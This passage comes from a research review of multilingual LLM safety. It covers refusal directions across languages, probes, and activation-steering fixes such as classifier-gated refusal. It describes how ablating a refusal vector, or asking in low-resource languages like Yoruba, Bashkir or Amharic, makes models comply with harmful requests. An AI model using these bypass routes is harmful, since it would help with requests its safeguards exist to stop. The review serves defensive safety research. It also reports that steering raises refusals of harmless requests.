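| GPT-4o mini | −1.21 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | −0.62 | −0.14 |

The Japanese reversal did not appear in either new model. Fukui calls it specific to Llama, but the samples are too small to establish that. Qwen's interval in Japanese runs from −1.10 to +0.68, which nearly reaches Llama's estimate. English results improved in all three models, though not significantly for Qwen. To check that the instruction was working, Fukui had set a threshold of a 20% rise in protective vocabulary. The instruction did not meet that threshold, and in GPT-4o mini's Japanese runs, protective vocabulary fell by 26%.

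Llama 3.3 70B may be an unreliable model for long group simulations. Fukui's *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) mentions pilot runs in which a measure of the model's "reading fidelity" in groups fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds. If something similar happened here, many of the later messages may have had little to do with what the other agents wrote.

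### English instructions, registration and culture

The language of the safety instruction is a serious confound. Fukui writes in one place that the instruction stayed in English in every condition, and in another that it was translated along with the other materials. The first version matches the supplement and the list of limitations. If it is correct, the English agents read the instruction in the language of their conversation and the Japanese agents didn't. Fukui acknowledges that this mismatch, rather than Japanese culture, could explain the reversal. The third study doesn't settle the question, because only the added instruction about individuals had a Japanese version.

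The abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, meaning that Fukui filed the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, but the methods section describes only the second, third and fourth that way. The first study, which produced the reversal, was exploratory. A pilot had suggested four hypotheses, none of which held up. Nobody predicted the reversal, so its $p$-value of .038 is weak evidence for it.

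Fukui also links the results to "power distance", a country-level measure of how readily people accept unequal power. Its correlation with the instruction's effect on the dissociation index was 0.474 ($p$ = .064). Fukui counts this as support because the registered criterion was a correlation above 0.3, but that criterion was set after the first batch of runs had shown a correlation of 0.56. Even a solid correlation with the effect on the dissociation index wouldn't explain why the pathology index rose in Japanese.

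### A replication that would settle the question

No one seems to have independently replicated the result yet. A simple first step would be to rescore the existing conversations, which Fukui has made public. Japanese and English speakers who don't know which agents had the instruction could judge whether each agent went along with the coercion, resisted it or protected its target. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026), a follow-up that uses similar indices, recommends replacing keyword counts with classification by a language model, checked against human judgment. Using a model would make it practical to score every message.

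New runs should vary the language of the conversation and the language of the instruction separately. Each group would talk in English or Japanese under one of five conditions: no instruction, the safety instruction in English or Japanese, or a neutral text of the same length in English or Japanese. The neutral texts would test whether any long English prompt disturbs a Japanese conversation. The preregistered main outcome should be the unstandardized percentage of agents that go along with the coercion at turns 5, 6 and 12.

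The number of runs per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $g$ is about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{g^2}$$

For $g$ = 0.5, close to the third study's estimate, the test needs 63 runs per condition, about four times as many as Fukui used. Ten conditions would take 630 runs per model, roughly half the size of the 16-language study. The test should include Llama 3.3 70B and several current models.

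The backfire would be real if the Japanese safety instruction made Japanese groups go along with coercion more often than they did with no instruction or with the neutral Japanese text. If only the English instruction had this effect, developers could fix the problem by translating it. If neither instruction had this effect but text in parentheses still increased, the original result would be an artifact of the index.

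## Measurements inside the model: is harm represented alike in every language?

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili. If it doesn't represent the harm in Swahili, it probably needs more training in that language. If it does represent the harm but doesn't act on it, a lower refusal threshold or a vector added to its activations might be enough.

Small models may also fail to understand the request, as Nawal and colleagues found in their tool study. When the small open models understood a request in one of the four lower-resource languages, they gave harmful replies about as often as in English (71.0% compared with 67.9%). When they didn't understand it, they gave harmful replies 53.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the same requests in English.

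It is hard to tell from the reply alone which of these cases applies. Asked in Swahili to help find a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral 7B offered to find one. Oppong and colleagues say in their main text that the model clearly understood the request, but the note beside the example reads only "limited understanding". Measuring activations should help, but three studies that did so reached conflicting conclusions.

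### Parallel refusal vectors

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one difference-of-means vector largely controls refusal. Removing it made chat models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wang and colleagues then tested whether the vector is the same across 14 languages. They compared the English vector $r_{\text{en}}$ with each other language's vector $r_\ell$ by their cosine:

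$$\cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell) = \frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_\ell}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert\,\lVert r_\ell\rVert}$$

The vectors were nearly parallel. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai vector raised compliance with harmful requests to around 90% or more in almost every language. Adding the English vector to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

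To explain why models still answer harmful requests outside English, Wang and colleagues point to how well the activations of harmful and harmless prompts separate. They used the silhouette score. If $a$ is a prompt's average distance to prompts of its own kind and $b$ its average distance to the other kind, the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

averaged over all prompts. Higher scores mean cleaner clusters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.32 in German, Thai, Chinese and Yoruba.

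This explanation fails for Yoruba, the case that most needs explaining. Llama's clusters were cleaner in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The choice of prompts may also partly explain why the vectors are parallel. Before building each vector, the team discarded harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse. That would leave an unusual minority of the Yoruba prompts, whose activations may be closer to those of English prompts than is typical for Yoruba.

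Ivanova repeated the work on Qwen2.5 14B with three more languages. The model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Only the Belarusian vector was nearly parallel to the English one. At layer 30, where Ivanova had extracted the English vector, the cosine between the Bashkir and English vectors was about −0.01. The Bashkir vectors aligned better with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik ones around layers 20 to 25. Measuring at only one layer can therefore miss a direction that two languages share at another layer.

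Removing the Bashkir vector had almost no effect on refusals in English. The evidence for a universal refusal direction is therefore good for languages in which a model refuses most harmful requests, but weak for other languages.

### Good rankings but low scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended the same prompts to 23 languages. These are the refusal rates by resource class:

| | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
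|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful refusal, Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful refusal, Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful refusal, average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless refusal, average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

Aziz and colleagues pooled data from the ten high-resource languages to compute one difference-of-means vector $v$ of length 1, and scored each prompt by how far its activation $h(x)$ lies along it, $s(x) = h(x)^{\top} v$. In most of the 23 languages, these scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones with an AUROC above 0.85, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. The scores were lower in low-resource languages, most clearly for harmful prompts. Adding the vector restored many refusals, but it took more of the vector to do so in low-resource languages. They conclude that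 the models often represent the harm but fail to act on it.

This is consistent with the low silhouette scores, because a silhouette score uses distances over all coordinates, most of which reflect topic and wording, while AUROC here uses a single direction. Suppose activations have 100 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the means for harmful and harmless prompts differ by 4 on one of them. The typical distance is about 14.1 within a group and 14.7 between groups, so the silhouette score is only 0.04, but the AUROC along that coordinate is 0.998.

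The judge model was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so the 43.9% refusal rate doesn't mean that the models gave harmful help in the other 56.1% of cases. In Dahir's Somali audit, most of Llama's non-refusals were unclear replies.

The high AUROC may partly reflect the prompts. The harmful ones came from attack benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so a vector could separate them by topic or style. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested this by training a probe on English and applying it to nine other languages. In one test, the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. In the other, all the prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones, as a question about killing a computer process resembles one about killing a person. These are some of the AUROCs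 for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Language | Alpaca | Look-alike requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Aya Expanse 8B gave similar results. On this evidence, the models can distinguish an obviously harmful Amharic request from an unrelated harmless one, but can barely distinguish it from a harmless one with similar wording.

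Translation errors could explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda used a small translation model, and one wrong word can erase the difference between two look-alike requests. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar overall translation scores but very different drops in AUROC (0.208 and 0.019), which suggests that translation isn't the whole explanation, though an overall score could miss errors in the few words that matter. Balani and Panda also describe their 200 "harmful" prompts as safe, apparently by mistake, since XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.

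Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself deteriorates in low-resource languages. But they trained their probe only on English, and the vector pooled from ten languages might work better on look-alikes. Pooling helped in one respect, since removing the pooled vector reduced refusals in Qwen and Gemma more than removing the English one did.

### Less than a tenth of the English signal

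Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English vector reappears in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built a difference-of-means vector $r_\ell$ for each language, then computed

$$R = 100\times\frac{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_\ell}{r_{\text{en}}^{\top} r_{\text{en}}} = 100\times\cos(r_{\text{en}}, r_\ell)\times\frac{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

A value of 100 means that harmful prompts in the language move activations as far along the English direction as they do in English. A negative value means that they move them the other way. These are the results for literal translations at layer 16:

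| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Only the figure for Swahili in Llama exceeds 10%. Rewriting the requests as local speakers might phrase them made little difference, changing the figures by at most about 3 points.

Dividing each figure by its cosine shows that the African-language vectors were 28% to 60% as long as the English ones. If they had pointed in the same direction as the English ones, the retained signal would also have been 28% to 60%, so most of the loss comes from direction.

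The directions may differ because the safe prompts came from different sources. The English ones came from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of translated text, and the others from versions of Aya, a multilingual set of instructions. Subtracting their averages leaves the effect of harm plus any other differences between the harmful and safe prompts.

As an illustration, suppose harm adds exactly the same vector, of length 1, in English and Twi. Suppose too that the difference between datasets adds a vector of length 3 in English, at right angles to the harm vector and to the dataset difference in Twi. Then

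$$R = 100\times\frac{1}{1^2+3^2} = 10\%$$

even though the two languages represent harm identically.

The same problem affects another finding in the paper. The vectors for literal and localized requests had cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, which Oppong and colleagues take as a sign that the two kinds of request are close in meaning. But both vectors come from subtracting the same safe average, so a large difference between the datasets would make them look alike whatever the requests meant.

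Kompella and Mahajan (2026), *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, got a very different result with matched prompts. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages, using harmful requests that were each paired with a harmless one. At layer 11, the harm vectors for five Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90 with the English vector. Their lengths were 22 to 25, compared with 37.4 for English. With these values, the formula for $R$ gives a retained signal of roughly 53% to 60%. Sarvam-30B probably handles Hindi much better than Llama handles Twi, so the matched prompts may explain only part of the difference.

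### Why AUROC and retained signal disagree

Suppose that switching from English to another language changes every score from $s$ to $a + ks$, with $k$ positive. AUROC stays the same because the prompts stay in the same order. The retained signal becomes 100$k$ percent, whatever the value of $a$, because $a$ cancels when the safe average is subtracted from the harmful one. A shift in only the harmful or only the safe prompts, which a difference between datasets can cause, would change the retained signal.

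AUROC can therefore be high even when little of the signal is retained. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts in English score 10 standard deviations apart. If another language keeps 27% of that gap with the same spread, its harmful and harmless prompts score 2.7 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.97. So the result for Swahili in Llama may be compatible with the 23-language study.

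The negative results are harder to reconcile. A negative retained signal means the average harmful prompt scores below the average safe one on the English vector. If the scores were bell-shaped, the AUROC would be below 0.5, however the scores were rescaled. The remaining discrepancy must come from differences in the prompts, the vectors or the layers.

The two studies share two models and two languages:

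| Model and language | Harmful refusal (Aziz and colleagues) | Retained signal (Oppong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili | 22.9% | −1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Amharic | 9.8% | −7.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Amharic | 4.4% | −1.2% |

Swahili in Llama has the highest figure in both columns, but Qwen refused about five times as often in Swahili as in Amharic, even though the retained signal was almost the same in the two languages. Four pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

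The choice of layer could matter for Llama, since Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 and Oppong and colleagues used layer 16. It is an unlikely explanation for Qwen, where they used layers 15 and 16. The other possible explanations are the prompts and the difference between a pooled vector and an English one. The mismatched safe prompts are the most likely cause, because they can produce a negative result even when harm is represented in the same way across languages.

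### A readable signal may go unused

A high AUROC doesn't prove that the model uses the information to produce its reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, notes that a probe may detect something merely correlated with its target, and that later layers may not use what the probe detects. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed the more direct test of removing the information and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

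The components that align with a probe can differ greatly from those that affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split Gemma 2 9B's activations into thousands of components and examined a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. Of the 100 components most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. Removing 16 components that ranked highly on both measures changed 13% of answers, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random ones.

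When Aziz and colleagues removed the refusal vector, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Llama and Gemma, so refusal in those languages depends on the vector. Models refuse less often in low-resource languages, but Ivanova's results suggest that these refusals depend on the same direction. Removing the English vector cut refusals from 12.1% to 2.3% in Bashkir and from 8.0% to 0.9% in Tajik.

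Adding the vector tests whether the later layers can still produce a refusal. In Ivanova's trial, adding the English vector lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. But adding a vector at high enough strength can make a model refuse harmless requests too, so the refusals don't prove that the model had represented the requests as harmful. The test needs a control that adds the same vector at the same strength to harmless requests.

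Kompella and Mahajan included that control. They took Indian-language requests that Sarvam-30B had answered and added the harm vector at every step of the reply. This turned 65% of the answers to harmful requests into refusals, but only 4% of the answers to harmless ones. A random vector of the same length produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. The model must therefore have encoded some difference between the two kinds of request, even though it had answered both. This is the best evidence so far that a model can represent harm without refusing the request, though it comes from one model and from languages it was built to handle.

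The vector that detects harm may also differ from the one that produces refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of a user's request grouped prompts by whether they were harmful. Activations at the last token of the whole input, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped prompts by whether the model would refuse. Adding the refusal vector made models refuse harmless requests, but it usually didn't change their answer when they were asked whether the request could cause harm, whereas adding the harm vector did.

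This makes the low scores in the 23-language study, which read activations at the final token, harder to interpret. If those scores partly measure an inclination to refuse, they would be lower in Swahili simply because the model refuses less often in that language. Steering a model toward refusal also doesn't always work. The few-shot gate that Aziz and colleagues tested as a remedy correctly flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests and steered Qwen toward refusing them, but Qwen still didn't refuse about 62% of the flagged requests.

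### An experiment to settle the disagreement

Researchers could start by swapping the data, computing the retained signal on the Swahili and Amharic prompts from the 23-language study and AUROC on those from the African study. If the retained signal in Qwen rose well above zero on the 23-language study's prompts, the choice of prompts would explain much of the conflict.

A fuller test would use Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and English. Native speakers would write 200 pairs of requests per language, one harmful and one harmless, with nearly the same wording, and translate them into English. The models would first summarize each request, so that researchers could separately analyze the requests the models misunderstood. With about this many prompts, Balani and Panda's 95% interval for the Amharic AUROC ran from 0.50 to 0.60, narrow enough to distinguish 0.56 from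 0.85.

The researchers would compute both measures from the same activations, at every layer and at both token positions. They would then repeat the calculation with general Aya prompts in place of the matched harmless requests, which would isolate the effect of the baseline. They would also train a probe in each language and test it on pairs kept out of its training. For requests that the model understood, the results would point to different remedies:

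| AUROC with the English vector | AUROC with the language's own probe | Likely explanation | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model represents harm much as it does in English | A new threshold or a stronger push along the English vector |
| Near 0.5 | High | The model represents harm in a different direction | A separate vector or probe for the language |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | A linear probe can't read harm from these activations | More training in the language |

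Finally, the researchers would add the English vector at several strengths to both requests in each pair. If refusals rose mainly for the harmful requests, the model would be using information it already had about harm. If they rose equally for both, the vector would only be forcing refusals, and the apparent gain in safety would come with more refusals of harmless requests.

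## Steering trials: one vector for all against steering that depends on context

If a model internally represents a Swahili request as harmful but answers it anyway, adding a vector to its activations might restore the refusal without retraining. The developer then has to decide whether one vector, added at one strength, can work for every input. Most relevant trials steered something other than refusal, such as sentiment or truthfulness, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

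### A push that helps most inputs and harms the rest

A fixed steering vector averages the changes that individual examples need. Suppose a model behaves best when a certain activation is 0, and four inputs start at −2, −2, −2 and 1. The ideal changes are +2, +2, +2 and −1, which average +1.25. Adding 1.25 to all four brings the first three much closer to 0 but moves the fourth from 1 to 2.25. The average distance from 0 falls from 1.75 to about 1.1, so the vector appears to work even though it made one input in four worse.

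Braun found that steering was more reliable when the training examples agreed in direction, which they don't here. It was also more reliable the more cleanly the activations for matching and non-matching answers separated along the steering vector. Braun's explanation is that many behaviors don't correspond to a single straight direction, so no fixed vector can describe them well.

Changing the training examples didn't solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each behavior, and they worked about equally well despite pointing in different directions. A behavior that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. Tan and colleagues had found that the same behaviors were hard to steer in two different models, and that vectors had less effect when the surrounding instructions changed. The difficulty therefore seems to depend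 mostly on the behavior. The tests used English multiple-choice questions, though, and a change of language could add other problems.

### Sentiment in eleven languages

*Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) compared an English steering vector with one pooled over 11 languages. The study used word lists, which are easier to obtain in Hausa or Javanese than labelled sentences. Each word was rated from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant). Each vector was the average activation for words rated above 0.8 minus the average for words rated below 0.2.

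Three small models then continued neutral sentences, such as one about turning on a computer, while the team steered them toward positive or negative sentiment. A continuation succeeded only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the language of the prompt. The table gives success rates with the English vector, then with the pooled one:

| Languages | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
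|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource (English, German, Chinese, Japanese) | 88.2% → 87.0% | 41.8% → 40.7% | 43.8% → 42.8% |
| Medium-resource (Indonesian, Icelandic, Estonian, Basque) | 69.3% → 71.8% | 20.9% → 23.4% | 25.1% → 26.5% |
| Low-resource (Hausa, Javanese, Sundanese) | 39.3% → 41.3% | 5.6% → 5.9% | 7.2% → 6.6% |

Pooling helped all three models in the medium-resource languages. In the low-resource ones, only Gemma's gain was statistically significant. The differences were small on average but larger for some languages. Pooling raised Gemma's success rate in Basque by 6.0 points and lowered Qwen's in Chinese by 5.4.

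The two vectors differed more when the team turned up the strength. At full strength, the English vector often reduced the output to incoherent text, especially in Qwen and Llama. The pooled vector was generally safer, although Gemma broke down with it too. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to length. The English vector is long, and activations for a language like Javanese occupy a smaller region, so the same push carries them further outside their normal range. Pooling shortens the vector because its components partly cancel. If $n$ vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine $c$, their average has length

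$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

With 11 languages and $c$ = 0.5, that is 0.74. The pooled vector can still be too long. In Gemma, it was about 2.5 times as long as a vector made from Javanese words alone.

If the English vector is too long, a developer could scale it down. The success rates in the table already reflect this, since the team used the English vector at strength 0.5 and the pooled one at 0.75 or 1. Once the strength is reasonable, pooling adds a few points to the success rate.

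Every tested language was among the eleven in the pool, so the trial can't show how well the vector would work in other languages. The word lists were machine-translated from an English list and kept the English ratings, so even the pooled vector reflects English speakers' sense of what is pleasant.

### When a language's own vector does worse than the average

Pooling can also beat a vector fitted to the language itself. Casola, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *SteerEval*, steered models that grade summaries, and measured how well the grades correlated with human ratings. For each of five languages, they took the average activation for 500 English sentences and subtracted the average for the same sentences in that language. They then averaged the five vectors into one. These are the correlations for COMET, a small model built to grade translations:

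| | German | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.248 | 0.266 | 0.358 | 0.380 | 0.290 |
| The language's own vector | 0.279 | 0.318 | 0.351 | 0.360 | 0.295 |
| Average of the five vectors | 0.275 | 0.303 | 0.364 | 0.392 | 0.297 |

In Russian and Turkish, the language's own vector worsened the grades and the average vector improved them. German and Spanish did best with their own vectors. Casola and colleagues suggest that averaging cancels noise specific to each language.

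The strength of steering could also explain the result. The team tuned it separately for each language's own vector, but used one preset value for the average. The tuned values may have fitted the tuning data too closely. (The preset value was negative, so the average vector improved the grades by pushing activations away from English.)

Both trials favor pooling. The pooled vector did better than an English-only vector in the medium-resource languages, and better than a language's own vector in three languages out of five. Neither trial compared pooling with a method that adapts to each input.

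### Choosing a vector by the nearest cluster

One way to adapt steering to context is to keep several vectors and choose among them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for truthfulness in *IDEEA*. They recorded activations for truthful and untruthful answers at the attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between tokens, and kept the heads where a linear probe best distinguished the two. At each of these heads, they used a standard algorithm to group the truthful activations into two to six clusters and the untruthful ones into the same number.

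The next step pairs each untruthful cluster with a truthful one. The vector for a pair runs from the center of the untruthful cluster to the center of the truthful one. With six clusters of each type there are 720 possible pairings, and the method picks the one whose vectors agree most in direction. For each new input, one version of the method adds the nearest cluster's vector, and the other adds the vector that changes the activation's direction least.

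The team tested six models on TruthfulQA and scored them by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so that a model couldn't score well by declining to comment. Compared with no steering, the nearest-cluster version raised this score by 28.5% on average and the other version by 34.2%. The best competing method, SEA, which applies the same transformation to every input, raised it by 17.4%.

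Half of the 34.2% comes from one model, Gemma 2 2B, whose score doubled from 0.279 to 0.572. Over the other five models, SEA did slightly better (21% against 20%). The advantage over a single difference-of-means vector at the same heads is more robust, because that vector raised the score by only 6% over those five models.

Making the method more flexible lowered its scores. When the team dropped the fixed pairs and used the vector from an input's nearest untruthful cluster to its nearest truthful one, scores fell on all six models compared with the nearest-cluster version. Letting the number of clusters vary between heads lowered them again. A developer who fits a separate vector for every small group might run into the same problem, because each vector would be fitted to fewer examples.

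The clusters are groups of similar activations, and nobody has shown that they would correspond to languages in a multilingual dataset. They might, since activations encode language strongly, but a language with few examples could end up in another language's cluster and get that cluster's vector.

### Learning the strength from the activation

Another approach keeps the direction fixed and lets the strength vary. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, calculate the strength from the activation itself:

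$$x' = x + \alpha(x)\,\hat r, \qquad \alpha(x) = w^{\top}x + b$$

The developer first computes a steering vector $\hat r$ for each layer in the usual way. The learned part, often called a gate, is the list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$. The developer trains it on prompts paired with replies that show the desired behavior, adjusting $w$ and $b$ to make those replies more probable while keeping the model's weights and the steering vectors fixed. The gate then computes a new strength for each token at each layer.

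In the example with four inputs, the steering direction is the number line. Setting $w$ = −1 and $b$ = 0 gives strengths of +2, +2, +2 and −1, which move all four inputs to 0. With $w$ = 0, the strength would be $b$ for every input, and the method would reduce to fixed steering.

Hsu and colleagues used only ten prompt-and-reply pairs for each of 11 tasks. On four models, learned steering strength did better than fixed strength in nearly every combination of model and task. Learned strength could also make one part of a reply more positive and another part more negative. But DSAS, a rival method that scales a single strength by the output of a probe, did no better than fixed strength, so adapting to the input doesn't help by itself.

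A gate can strengthen, weaken or reverse a vector but cannot otherwise change its direction. If refusal in Yoruba depended on a direction at right angles to the English one, the English vector would not work there at any strength.

### Nine models, nine languages and fourteen behaviors

In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested gates on a harder problem, steering nine models to write in a chosen language and show a chosen behavior at the same time, such as answering formally in Polish. Nine languages and 14 behavior directions, such as formal or informal and toxic or non-toxic, made 126 combinations.

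For most behaviors, the score is the harmonic mean of how often the model used the right language, how well it showed the behavior and how relevant its answer was. For two scores $a$ and $b$, the harmonic mean is $2ab/(a+b)$, so 90 and 10 give 18, while their ordinary average is 50. A method that often produces irrelevant text therefore scores low even if it always uses the right language.

| Method | English | Arabic | Average of nine languages |
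|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 73.3 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| Constant strength | 70.6 | 26.5 | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 71.2 | 57.7 | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first in place | 81.8 | 74.2 | 78.3 |
| Gates trained jointly | 82.5 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

English scored 44 points higher than Arabic with constant steering strength, and the difference shrank to 3 points with jointly trained gates. English and Arabic here are the languages the model had to write in. The questions came in several languages, so the Arabic score of 26.5 doesn't measure how well steering worked for people who wrote in Arabic.

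The paper describes its data as English-only in one place and mixed-language in another. The English-only data produced the behavior vectors, and the mixed-language data were the test questions and the contrasting texts for the language vectors. Constant steering and the gates therefore used the same behavior vectors, and the gates did better in Arabic by changing only the strength of those vectors. This is good evidence that a direction found in English can work in another language at the right strength.

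Joint training accounts for about half of the improvement. The team tuned each constant strength with only one vector active, then applied two vectors at once. Steering toward Arabic alone scored 64.1 with constant strength, so much of the drop to 26.5 comes from combining it with a behavior. Gates trained one at a time raised the overall average from 49.6 to 64.8, which was below plain instructions in the prompt. Training the gates together added the other 17.7 points. We don't know how constant strengths would have scored if the team had tuned them jointly.

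Constant strength scored higher than a gate for steering toward English alone, 92.1 against 85.7. ORBIT, another adaptive method in the trial, rotates activations by an amount that depends on the current token. It scored 77.9 in English and 22.4 in Arabic, a wider gap than with constant strength.

None of the nine languages is low-resource by the web-archive cut-offs that Aziz and colleagues use. Seven are high-resource, and Arabic and Korean are medium-resource. Gurgurov and colleagues report that the gates also transferred to six new languages, including Hindi and Czech, but none of these is as poorly covered as Amharic or Yoruba.

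### Switching refusal on with a classifier

The most direct test for safety is the few-shot gate of Aziz and colleagues, which uses a classifier to decide whether to push toward refusal. It works as follows:

1. Compute a harm vector for each of ten high-resource languages, and describe every prompt by ten numbers that locate its activation along the directions these vectors span.
2. Train a logistic classifier on those numbers, using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from each high-resource language, plus 32 of each from the target language.
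3. Set a threshold on the classifier's score.
4. If a new prompt scores above the threshold, add the pooled harm vector at a preset strength. Otherwise, remove the part of the activation that lies along that vector.

The 32 target-language examples per class matter because scores run lower in low-resource languages. High-resource examples outnumber them by about 62 to 1 in training the classifier, but the target-language examples have much more influence if they also determine the threshold. The paper describes setting the threshold in two ways, once as using only the target-language examples and once as using the whole training set.

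The team compared the gate with two other adaptive methods. CAST adds a refusal vector at a fixed strength when an input meets a condition, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength to the input. All three had the same training data. The table gives harmful refusal minus harmless refusal, in percentage points, averaged over Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
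|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer | 11.3 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 6.8 |
| CAST | 15.4 | 63.0 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| Few-shot gate, high-resource examples only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Few-shot gate with 32 target-language examples per class | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The few-shot gate improved on no steering by 20.5 points. CAST made almost no difference on average, and AdaSteer backfired by making the models refuse 52.8% of harmless requests. AdaSteer may not have had a fair test, because it averaged 29.4 with its original training data, though that is still below no steering.

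In Llama, steering gated by a classifier fitted only to well-resourced languages cut refusals of harmful requests in Khmer from 44.8% to 25.3%. When the classifier mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one, the method removes the harm vector and can suppress a refusal that the model would otherwise have given. With 32 Khmer examples per class, the refusal rate for these requests rose to 58.2%.

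For Qwen and Gemma, most of the benefit came from high-resource data alone. Pooling across languages and adapting to the input therefore work together here. The harm vector is the same for every language, and the classifier controls when it is applied.

### Errors, lost knowledge and extra labels

The gate improved results overall but slightly raised over-refusal, from 9.8% to 12.7% of harmless requests. The rise was much larger for Qwen in Sinhala, where refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, from 11.6% to 25.6%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 41.4% to 74.7%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. Requests that only sound dangerous could cause more false alarms, since an English probe could barely distinguish them from harmful requests in Amharic.

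The harmful requests that still got through did so for different reasons in different models. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 93.7% of them, so a better threshold could help. In Qwen, it had flagged 67.8%, but adding the vector had not produced a refusal. Those cases need stronger or different steering, or more training in the language. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes.

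Steering can also damage a model's knowledge. Gurgurov and colleagues measured this on two Llama models with multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant-strength vectors. The gates avoided most of the damage, but a loss of nearly 7 points is large if a safeguard runs on every request.

Aziz and colleagues found no loss of knowledge from the few-shot gate, but their test could hardly have detected one. Qwen and Gemma scored between 23% and 30% on four-option questions in low-resource languages, where guessing gives 25%, so their scores had little room to fall. The gate added at most 2.2% to the time needed to write a reply, so the extra computation is not a serious objection.

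Labelling is a bigger burden. The few-shot gate needs 64 labelled prompts per language, or 6,400 for a hundred languages, and people who can check them. Jointly trained gates must be trained separately for every combination of language and behavior.

Examples from one low-resource language sometimes work for another. For Gemma, the classifier's average F1 score was 0.912 when the examples came from the tested language and 0.908 when they came from a different one. For Llama, the average fell from 0.804 to 0.628. A developer would therefore have to check each model before relying on examples from another language.

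New kinds of request cause similar trouble. IndoSafety is a safety benchmark for languages of Indonesia. Llama's classifier, trained without examples from it, reached a balanced accuracy of 56.0% on the benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. One example per class raised this to 71.3%. Gemma's best classifier scored 90.2%. These figures don't show whether the models went on to refuse.

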